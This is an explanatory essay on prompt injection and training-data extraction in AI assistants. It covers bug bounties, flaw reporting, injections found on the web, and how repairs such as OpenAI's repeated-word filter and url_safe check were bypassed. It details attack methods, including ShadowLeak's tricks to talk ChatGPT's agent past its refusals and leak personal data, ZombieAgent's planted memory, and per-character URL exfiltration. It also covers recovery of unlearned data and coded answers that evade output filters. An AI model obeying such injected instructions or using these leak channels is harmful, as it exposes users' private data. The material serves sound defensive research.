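In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. This threshold means OpenAI doesn't have to investigate flukes, but it also excludes some attacks that would still be useful to an attacker. Someone who sent five emails, each with an independent 20% chance of working, would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

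The programme also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Jailbreaks are outside its scope. The rules don't list memorised training text, although OpenAI confirmed in 2024 that Dropbox's method of extracting it was a vulnerability. OpenAI may reward unlisted flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The second condition is hard to apply to memorised text, because blocking a particular prompt is a discrete remedy but leaves the text in the model's weights.

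Google extended its bug bounty to training data extraction in October 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Google expands AI bug bounty program rewards* (2023). It later set up a separate programme for AI products. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's examples of a qualifying flaw, an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

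Anthropic takes reports of vulnerabilities in its systems through the platform HackerOne. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic, unlike Google and OpenAI, lets reporters stay anonymous. The term "vulnerability" is broad, so it is unclear whether a model reproducing a passage of its training text would qualify.

Microsoft's severity classification includes training data, but it requires confidence that the extracted text is accurate. An outsider who extracts private text can rarely meet that requirement.

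Developers and the people who report a behaviour can also disagree about whether it is a flaw. Dropbox told OpenAI that some short prompts kept GPT-4 writing for more than ten minutes, which an attacker could use to run up costs or tie up the service. OpenAI added a time limit but did not confirm the behaviour as a bug.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from "abuse risks", which are often inherent in a feature and call for limits on misuse at scale. A developer could put many context leaks in the second category, since the assistant is meant to read email and follow links. The distinction is reasonable, but it lets a company acknowledge a leak without promising to fix it.

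A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. Software companies often assign the numbers for their own products. Microsoft assigned them to EchoLeak and SearchLeak, even though customers had nothing to install for EchoLeak. OpenAI repaired ZombieAgent, but Radware's account of it gives no CVE number. The absence of a number is therefore weak evidence that a hosted assistant had no serious flaw.

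The catalogue suits flaws in particular versions of a product. It suits memorised text less well, because the same weights may be used in a chat website, an API and products sold by other companies. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model version and how the reporter accessed it, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

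### A common form for AI flaws

In 2025, several researchers proposed a shared reporting system. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems and, between June and August that year, consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who handle the reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

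The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. Breitenbach and Wood say that the repeated-token attack also works on other companies' models and on open ones. A report sent only to OpenAI wouldn't reach the developers of those models.

Reporters using the proposed system, FLARE-AI, first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs reporters of such material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on earlier answers. The reporter can download the finished report or have the system send it to several developers, flaw databases and coordinating bodies at once. FLARE-AI doesn't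 keep a central copy, which would be valuable to attackers until the flaw was fixed.

Adoption was at an early stage when the paper appeared in 2026. A demo was online, and several of the organisations that helped design it had committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues defer the question of whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Receiving reports in a common format also doesn't oblige a developer to tell anyone what it changed.

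With the form, Harrow's customer would at least not have to choose whether to report to Harrow or the developer. He would still have to recognise the sentence about the depot as a flaw worth reporting.

### Injections on live websites

Attackers and website owners already plant prompt injections on public pages, but few of the known examples try to steal data. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

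About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to influence reputations. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. None of the ten most common templates included a request for private data.

The researchers also tested such injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

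Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of injections aimed at stealing data. The theft attempts were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

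The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied mainly on the same public archive, Common Crawl, and both searched for known phrases. Such a search might have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. More importantly, an attacker who wanted the finance manager's depot plans would email her, and an archive of public pages doesn't include private emails.

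*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security company Forcepoint, describes more worrying examples, in which attackers tried to steal API keys (the passwords that programs use) and commit financial fraud. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that one page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Forcepoint thinks templates shared across sites suggest organised tooling, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

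Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reported injections in its monitoring data. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says these included an attempt to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, which Unit 42 called the first observed case. The attempt was dishonest and possibly criminal, but it was meant to change a decision and didn't require any confidential data.

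In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Such tools would make attempts easier, but their existence doesn't show that anyone has lost data to them.

### Demonstrations reported as thefts

Some accounts describe attempts or demonstrations as successful crimes. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents and attributed the warning to Google. Google's post describes instructions found on web pages but doesn't identify any company agent that followed them.

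The OECD runs a monitor that separates harms that have happened from those that might. Its entry *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* classes ZombieAgent as a harm that has happened because "incidents of data theft had already occurred". But Radware's report describes only attacks that its own researchers carried out, and it names no victims.

The OECD labels both the summary and the reasoning as AI-generated and says they don't represent its official views. The program probably mistook Radware's successful tests for real thefts. Real thefts may still have happened, but the entry contains no evidence of them. A count of incidents from the monitor would include this one anyway.

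None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost confidential data to a criminal through prompt injection of an assistant. The closest case is the Dragos experiment, in which thieves used decoy Amazon keys that had appeared only in prompts. This is good evidence that criminals are interested in what people type into models, but the thieves may have obtained the keys from a company that handled the prompts, without attacking a model.

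### Why thefts might go unnoticed

The small number of confirmed thefts is reassuring only if victims would probably notice a theft. If each theft had an independent 50% chance of becoming public, ten thefts would all stay hidden about one time in a thousand. If the chance were 1%, a hundred thefts would all stay hidden about 37% of the time.

Nobody knows how likely these thefts are to be detected, but the chance is probably low for attacks such as ShadowLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak as invisible to a company's own defences. ZombieAgent also sent data from OpenAI's servers, so its victims would have depended on OpenAI to search its records. Radware's timeline ends with the repair and mentions no search for earlier thefts.

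Injections on public web pages leave text that anyone can find, so the scarcity of known theft attempts there is evidence that such attempts are rare. The lack of reported thefts from mailboxes is much weaker evidence that those thefts are rare.

All this evidence concerns information in the context, and none of these reports describe criminal use of training data extraction. Criminals may have had little reason to try it, because the repeated-word attack exposed only dozens of people's contact details and the attacker couldn't choose whose. Such an attack would also be hard to notice. OpenAI's logs might contain the requests, but nothing would have alerted the people whose phone numbers were exposed, who may never have used ChatGPT.

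## Two repairs and how each was bypassed

OpenAI began filtering prompts after the repeated-word attack exposed those phone numbers. After thefts of email and chat data, it introduced a series of rules about which web addresses ChatGPT may open. Outside researchers tested both repairs and published ways around them.

### The repeated-word filter

Dropbox's security team had seen the behaviour before anyone explained it. In April 2023, while reviewing the company's AI features, the team found that long runs of repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions. By October it had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test that Breitenbach and Wood describe, the team put a common word, repeated 16,000 times, between two questions. GPT-3.5 ignored the first question and repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. The team assumed the models had made up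 the strange text in such replies.

In November 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that some of this text was training data. By early January 2024, OpenAI was refusing prompts that repeated a single token too many times. This rule stops the attack only if the attack requires repeating a single token. OpenAI had some reason to think it did, because Nasr and colleagues had found that repeating words of two or three tokens didn't work.

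Dropbox then found, by chance, a two-token string that did work. When a prompt repeated it 2,048 times, GPT-3.5 replied with a description of jq, a program for processing data files. The subject isn't surprising, since the string contained jq's name, but four sentences of the reply nearly matched the jq documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens in common.

Breitenbach and Wood argue that GPT-3.5 would be extremely unlikely to match more than 100 tokens in a row by chance. But the matches were spread over four sentences, and none reached the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. Still, memorisation is by far the most likely reason for four near-copies from one page.

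The attack also worked on GPT-4, which produced twelve verses of Genesis when given 12,000 repetitions of a different two-token phrase. The verses closely but not exactly matched the 2016 edition of one English translation. Breitenbach and Wood couldn't get the same wording by asking GPT-4 for the passage in every version it could quote. The verses didn't appear on every attempt, but a run with 13,000 repetitions produced them again, along with verses from two other books of the Bible. The verses are weaker evidence of exact copying than the jq text, but GPT-4 is very unlikely to have composed them independently.

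Both texts are public and widely copied, so the experiment didn't show that the new attack could extract anything private. It also doesn't explain why pairs of tokens worked for Dropbox and not for Nasr and colleagues. Dropbox may have succeeded because it put all the repetitions in the prompt, while Nasr and colleagues mostly asked the model to do the repeating.

OpenAI widened the filter within five days of Dropbox's report, and the wider filter blocked the jq string. Breitenbach and Wood don't report whether it also catches longer repeated units or repetitions with small variations. A filter that looks for repetition in the prompt would miss a short request to repeat a phrase forever. When Dropbox sent GPT-4 an eight-token request of this kind, the model repeated the phrase for more than 10,700 tokens.

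Dropbox's tests ended in early 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests of Google's models. Gemini 1.5 Pro often diverged but output little training text, and a disguised request made Gemini 2.5 Flash diverge in 2025. None of these experiments shows what OpenAI's later models would do if a prompt got past the filter. The filter also runs on OpenAI's servers, so a company that hosts an open model has to build its own.

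### Images that carry data out

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023 that their chatbots could leak data through images. His post *Bing Chat* describes an attack on Microsoft's assistant, which could read the web page a user had open. He showed that text on the page, such as a stranger's comment or an advertisement, could take control of the assistant. Two exchanges later, Bing Chat added an image to its answer. The image's address contained a roughly 200-character summary of the page and the conversation, plus a secret from the page. When the browser requested the image, it sent this text to Rehberger's server.

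Microsoft responded by letting the browser load images only from a few Bing domains. Rehberger later dated this to May 2023, but he originally wrote that Microsoft told him about the fix on June 15. The rule works as long as nobody can use a permitted site to pass data to an outsider. EchoLeak and SearchLeak later did that with Teams and Bing.

Other companies' lists of approved domains have failed in different ways. Willison describes a 2025 attack on Salesforce's AI agent, whose list included an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales prospects. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, although it could contact only approved domains. One of these was Anthropic's own, so PromptArmor had the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

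OpenAI was slower to act. It first marked Rehberger's report "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. In December 2023, OpenAI added a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the web version of ChatGPT sent the image's address to OpenAI's servers, which labeled it safe or unsafe.

The check depended on OpenAI recognising dangerous addresses, and OpenAI didn't publish its criteria. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger reports trying 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, of which nine passed. He couldn't tell why the image for "a" was judged safe and "d" wasn't, but he could spell "hi" by having ChatGPT display two images.

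Because the web app itself requested the check, OpenAI had to add the check to each of its other apps separately. The iPhone app didn't have it at first, and Rehberger later found that the Mac app didn't either. Willison (2023) called the solution "half-baked".

The security company Tenable found another way to bypass url_safe, which it reported in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that url_safe always accepted links to Bing. Bing's search results use Bing links that redirect the browser to the listed site, so Tenable could load images from its own site through them. The advisory doesn't demonstrate data theft, but it shows that approving the first site in a chain of redirects doesn't control where the chain ends. OpenAI hadn't fixed the problem when Tenable published the advisory.

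### Ready-made addresses

ChatGPT can also open web pages itself, and OpenAI had a different rule for that. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, found that ChatGPT would open an address that appeared in the prompt, but not one it had to complete with the user's data. This seems safe, because the attacker already knows everything in an address he wrote.

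Schwartzman gave ChatGPT a list of web addresses, one for each age group, and told it to open the one that matched the user. None of the addresses contained the user's age, but the attacker could learn the user's age group by seeing which one ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT could infer the group from a remark about finishing school or retiring soon, even if it didn't know the user's exact age.

To send longer data, Schwartzman used a separate set of ten addresses for each digit position, so a seven-digit postcode took seven visits. The sets had to be separate because ChatGPT didn't open the same address twice, probably since it had stored the page. It also opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the attack to ten characters at a time. OpenAI's bug bounty program rejected his report as not applicable.

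Radware's ShadowLeak attack, reported to OpenAI in June 2025, targeted ChatGPT's deep research agent, which can spend up to half an hour searching the web and a user's email. The attack didn't need a list of addresses. The url_safe check protected users only if data left through what the app displayed. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the check restricted the images a user's browser could load, but that the researchers saw no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open.

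The attacker disguised the email as a message about a company restructuring. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another message and put them into a web address on the attacker's server.

Radware's early attempts failed because the agent treated plain requests to send out personal data as malicious, and searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The researchers made progress when they blamed failed attempts on connection trouble and told the agent to retry. The agent still didn't put readable personal details into the address, so they told it to encode the details first, supposedly for security. Radware says this version succeeded every time, but what appears to be the same email succeeded half the time in OpenAI's tests.

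OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. A company spokesperson confirmed to The Record that OpenAI had received the report (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). Radware said it had seen no criminal use of the attack.

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. This repair again relied on the assumption that a fixed address can't carry information, which Schwartzman had disproved more than a year earlier.

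In September 2025, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that got past the rule by using a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT opened these addresses one after another to spell out the stolen text. To keep the characters in order, Radware gave each one a different address for each position in a block, so a block of ten characters requires 260 addresses for the letters and 100 for the digits. ChatGPT never has to open the same address twice within a block, so storing visited pages would do little to stop the attack.

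ZombieAgent also got around a restriction on memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it couldn't use its memory feature in the same chat, which should have stopped a hostile email from planting lasting instructions. It also wouldn't open an attacker's web addresses from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant an instruction in memory that told ChatGPT to read the attacker's email before every answer. The email contained the web addresses, so ChatGPT didn't need to get them from memory.

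### Only addresses that are already public

OpenAI repaired the vulnerability behind ZombieAgent in December 2025. According to the press account *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the repair let ChatGPT open a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026) describes a similar rule for all automatic loading of pages and images. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If an exact address is in its records, ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

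An address that the crawler recorded before a conversation can't contain anything copied from that conversation, even if an attacker owns the site. Limiting the agent to recorded addresses would have stopped ShadowLeak, because the address containing the employee's details didn't exist until the agent wrote it. It would also have stopped ZombieAgent, unless the attacker had first got his addresses into the crawler's index.

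OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The index produces fewer warnings, but new pages and private links still trigger them.

The rule protects only the parts of a product that apply it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, yet ZombieAgent was opening the attacker's addresses in September. The stronger check probably covered images but not yet the links that ChatGPT opened while reading email. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the new rule or use it, and says he has often seen this with good security measures.

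Two cases from other products show how easily a new feature can create a gap:

- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which such an email contained an outside image that leaked data when the user opened the message.
- Some messaging apps fetch a preview of every link they receive. PromptArmor points out that if an AI agent writes a link containing private data, the app may send the data out before anyone clicks. A check in the agent's browsing tool wouldn't cover a request that the messaging app makes.

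Text pasted into the chat might be another gap. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats any address in a user's own message as safe for the rest of the session. If that includes pasted addresses, an attacker who persuades someone to paste a long prompt could supply a complete set of addresses without getting them into the index.

### How much can still leak

The index prevents ChatGPT from writing data into an address, but ChatGPT can still choose which address to open. OpenAI's paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this, according to Rehberger. An attacker with an ordinary blog may already have 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit.

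A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If ChatGPT can choose among *N* addresses, one request carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A series of *k* requests can take *Nᵏ* different forms, so it carries up to

*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

With 36 addresses, each request carries about 5.2 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so four requests are enough. With 1,000 addresses, the attacker can assign one to each three-digit number and get the code in two requests.

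| Addresses to choose from | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for 200 random letters and digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 1,034 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6 | 312 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 104 |

Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bing Chat sent about 200 characters in a single request. Sending that much through the public index would take 104 requests even with 1,000 pages, so the new rule makes it much harder to copy a whole email. An attacker could reduce the number of requests by assigning pages to common words instead of letters, since English is more predictable than random characters, but a long message would still take many requests.

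A short secret, however, can leak in a single request. Suppose Harrow has eight depots, and an attacker knows that one will close. He needs only eight indexed pages, one for each depot, and an email that tells the assistant to open the page for the depot that will close. That request reveals 3 bits, enough to identify the depot. A competitor might value this information more than the rest of the finance manager's email.

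Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit doesn't reach the attacker's server, or banning repeat visits within a session. Either measure would make it hard for an attacker with only one page per letter to spell a word with a double letter. Rehberger had not recently tested whether ChatGPT does either, though Schwartzman's experience suggests that it stored pages in 2024.

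A limit on repeats doesn't protect a login code, however. An attacker with 36 pages can still arrange four different ones in

36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720

ways, more than the million he needs. With 1,000 pages, two different ones give 999,000 ordered pairs, enough for all but one in a thousand codes.

The limit is more useful if requests also arrive in an unpredictable order, because the attacker then learns only which pages were visited. Each page gives one yes-or-no answer, so 36 pages can reveal at most 36 bits per session, or about seven random characters. But 1,000 pages can still reveal up to 1,000 bits, or about 193 characters.

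Limiting the number of requests would help more against an attacker with a large site. An attacker with 1,000 pages could extract about 100 bits, or 19 random characters, under the limit of ten requests per prompt that Schwartzman encountered. The attacker could plant a memory to steal more over several prompts, as ZombieAgent did, but OpenAI would then have more chances to notice an odd series of visits to one site.

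These figures are upper limits, and a real attack would probably achieve less. The attacker has to get the pages into OpenAI's index and insert a long list of them into the victim's context. The model then has to follow the list without mistakes. In 2024, Schwartzman found that ChatGPT often opened the wrong addresses until he included a short program to work out the right ones. Today's models would probably make fewer errors.

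OpenAI has made progress since 2023. It took eight months to introduce url_safe, and nobody outside the company could predict which addresses would pass. The rule against altering addresses forced attackers to send text one character at a time, and the index forces them to prepare the pages in advance. Outsiders can also work out how much might still leak under the latest rule, because it depends on a stated property of an address rather than a list of suspicious patterns. The repeated-word filter has no comparable property, so nobody can tell from Dropbox's tests how many other prompts might work.

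### Following links at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude had a similar rule, which an attack in 2026 bypassed through a small exception. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only exact addresses that the user had entered or that its search tool had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened (Willison, 2026).

Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following one link for each letter of the user's name. Each link led to a page with another set of links, and the site recorded which ones Claude followed. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way.

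He didn't need to put a long list of addresses in the prompt, since the site could generate new links at each step. A ban on repeat visits wouldn't have helped, because every page was new. OpenAI's index would have blocked pages created during the attack. Anthropic said it had already found the problem and paid no reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

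Rules about addresses also don't cover other outbound channels, such as ChatGPT's domain-name lookups and shared software store. Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered personal accounts an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts outgoing requests more broadly. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker then can't see which page ChatGPT chose, however many pages he has in the index.

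OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* notes that hostile text can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, but Willison takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief. The arithmetic supports his view for short secrets such as login codes.

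## Why a repair may not cover the next attack, and when it does

OpenAI's repeated-word filter and its early rules about web addresses each stopped a known attack but not a close variant of it. Researchers with no deadline and full access to the training data have built repairs that failed in similar ways, so hurried engineering might explain OpenAI's two cases but not all such failures. Better engineering would only partly remove the reasons the researchers' repairs failed.

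### Near-copies that pass a filter

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this filter on a famous function from the video game Quake. When given the opening lines, Copilot stopped before completing the function. The researchers then put a comment symbol in front of each line, and Copilot produced the whole function in the same style. Translating some of the variable names into French also worked. The filter looked for overlaps of about 150 characters, which these small changes broke up.

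Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter without any such trick, because when the researchers prompted it with widely copied text, it produced a near-copy with changed capitalization, small mistakes or spaces in place of tabs.

GitHub hadn't published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one for GPT-Neo, whose training text is public. Before the model adds a token, their program checks whether it would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training text, and if so, makes the model choose a different one. Searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so the program uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. An index of every ten-token run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The researchers shrank it to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out rarer runs, and their experiments covered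 only runs that occurred at least ten times.

The filter stopped GPT-Neo from copying any indexed run exactly, but the model still produced close copies. When the filter blocked a token, the model might misspell the word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue with the original text. In a separate measurement without the filter, the share of passages counted as memorised by the models was up to twice as high when near-copies were included. The researchers caution that their threshold for a near-copy doesn't always match a human reader's judgement.

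The filter made outputs considerably less similar to the training text at every model size tested, and no prompt could make the model copy an indexed run of text exactly. With a complete index, the filter would have blocked every 50-token match that Nasr and colleagues counted in the repeated-word attack.

That would help a novelist more than it would help Harrow, because the model could change a word or two around the four-digit key-safe code and still reveal it. The smaller index wouldn't have included the ticket, because the ticket occurs only once.

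### Removing the most exposed records

Harrow could instead find the tickets that leak most easily, delete them and fine-tune the model again. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on models that classify small photographs. The researchers used membership inference, an attack that predicts whether an image was in a model's training set. They trained 200,000 models, each on a random half of 50,000 images, and scored each image by how often the attack's prediction was correct. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment on the other 45,000.

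The attack originally identified 1.5% of the training images, at a setting that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 images from outside the training set. Most of its successes were among the 5,000 most exposed images, and it identified only 0.1% of the others. After the model was retrained without those 5,000, the same attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, about six times the 0.1% expected from the original results.

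Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer exposes the next. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause. The effect also wasn't due to the removal freeing up space in the model for memorising other images, because the remaining images were still exposed when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another collection.

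This probably happens because an unusual image stands out more once similar but even more unusual images are gone. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in text extracted from language models. They inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training text every address it output, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on what was left. The same prompts then extracted addresses that the first model had not output. To check whether random variation between training runs explained this, they also retrained five models without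 deleting anything. The models with deletions output more new addresses in all five comparisons.

The same experiment provides the best argument for removal. After four rounds, the 25,000 prompts extracted no more addresses. Borkar and colleagues warn that other prompts might still extract some, but repeated removal did at least work against a fixed set of prompts. Harrow could probably afford to fine-tune a model four times on 40,000 tickets, though a developer could hardly retrain a large commercial model from scratch that many times.

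Adding data can also expose older records. When the researchers trained models on more addresses, the number they could extract from the original group rose as much as sevenfold. In addition, 177 addresses became extractable only after later training on similar names, and all but ten of these stayed hidden when the researchers removed text with matching names from that training. If Harrow adds next year's tickets to the model, it will need to test this year's tickets again, even if none of them leaked before.

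### Forgetting and suppression

Unlearning is meant to avoid the cost of retraining. Many methods reverse the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes the information or only hides it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two open models until the models could recite every detail, then used five unlearning methods to remove some of the details.

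After one unlearning method, the model answered questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget with nonsense and scored 100% for forgetting. But the method had pushed the correct characters so far down the model's rankings that the researchers recovered nearly 97% of the information by choosing the least likely character at each position. They considered only letters or only digits each time, because Canadian postcodes alternate between the two.

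The 97% comes from a test on the postcodes of only five people, and the score counts individual characters. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a visitor to Harrow's website doesn't have. Still, the result wasn't luck, because when the researchers tried the same method on a model that had never seen those postcodes, it did no better than before.

Another method trained the model to decline questions about the forgotten details. For this method, the researchers chose the *most* likely characters that could form a valid answer. The table shows the average error, where 0% means every answer was correct. Each detail has its own error measure, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

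| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error when restricted to valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The model had mostly learned to say "I don't know", much as alignment training had made ChatGPT stop reciting text it still remembered.

Some recovery methods need only ordinary messages. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by emphasising key words in the prompt, which worked about twice as well as sampling answers at random. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. At Harrow, a model that no longer gave a customer's address might still name the depot nearest her home.

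Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a model was made to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless examples were more effective at restoring forgotten text when they shared its sentence structure than when they shared its subject. If a company's support tickets all follow one template, fine-tuning on new tickets could therefore bring back forgotten ones.

Some unlearning methods resist recovery better than others. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose results survived quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely and had restored forgotten text in earlier work. Hu and colleagues also found a method that mostly withstood their simple recovery techniques, although searching through many candidate postcodes still got closer to the truth than random guessing. In their tests, settings that resisted recovery often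 damaged the model's other abilities. A developer that claims to have removed a record should therefore show that it tried to recover the record and that the model is still useful.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is hard to repair even when the model has memorised nothing sensitive. A database can keep commands separate from data, but as David C argues, a language model only predicts the next token. If Harrow's software labels an email as data, the label is more text in the model's input, which can make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions but can't guarantee that it won't.

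David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The outsider can't read the finance manager's email, but her assistant can, so he gets the assistant to read it for him. Programmers can fix this in ordinary software, for example by checking who is behind a request, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He says they may be a poor choice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

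He also worries about a repeat of the attacks on databases, which peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and such attacks are now rare. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and this time there may never be a complete fix.

People also receive instructions and information through the same channel, and most of them don't follow every instruction a stranger sends. A model could likewise become very good at ignoring strangers' instructions. OpenAI says that most of the data-theft attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because training makes the model refuse. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a human agent. However, it gives no figures, and it can only report on attacks that someone noticed.

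Even by OpenAI's account, training doesn't guarantee protection. The company compares an assistant to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund.

### A theoretical limit on filters

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of an answer in every case, so a filter that checks meaning as well as wording may not fully solve the problem of near-copies. The argument depends on the assumption that the model is good at following instructions, including instructions about how to express its answer.

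A user and a model can share a code that hides information from a filter. Suppose Harrow's filter blocks any answer that reveals the discount limit. A visitor tells the assistant to mention rain if the limit is above 15% and sunshine if it isn't. A sentence about rain is harmless on its own, so a filter that sees only the answer would have to block all talk of the weather to stop this. A filter that also reads the visitor's message might catch this code, but the visitor could use any number of others.

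In general, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. For instance, a model can write computer programs, and no procedure can work out what every possible program will print.

An attacker can also split the secret into harmless pieces, which *LLM Censorship* calls mosaic prompting. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of 32 possible discount limits, though no single answer reveals much.

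*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about filters on both prompts and answers. Its result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that some problems take too long for any practical computer to solve, and it applies to filters that can't inspect the model's internal workings. The encrypted attack on Grok is a rough example. Grok could run a program to decrypt the instructions, but a filter that only read the web page could not.

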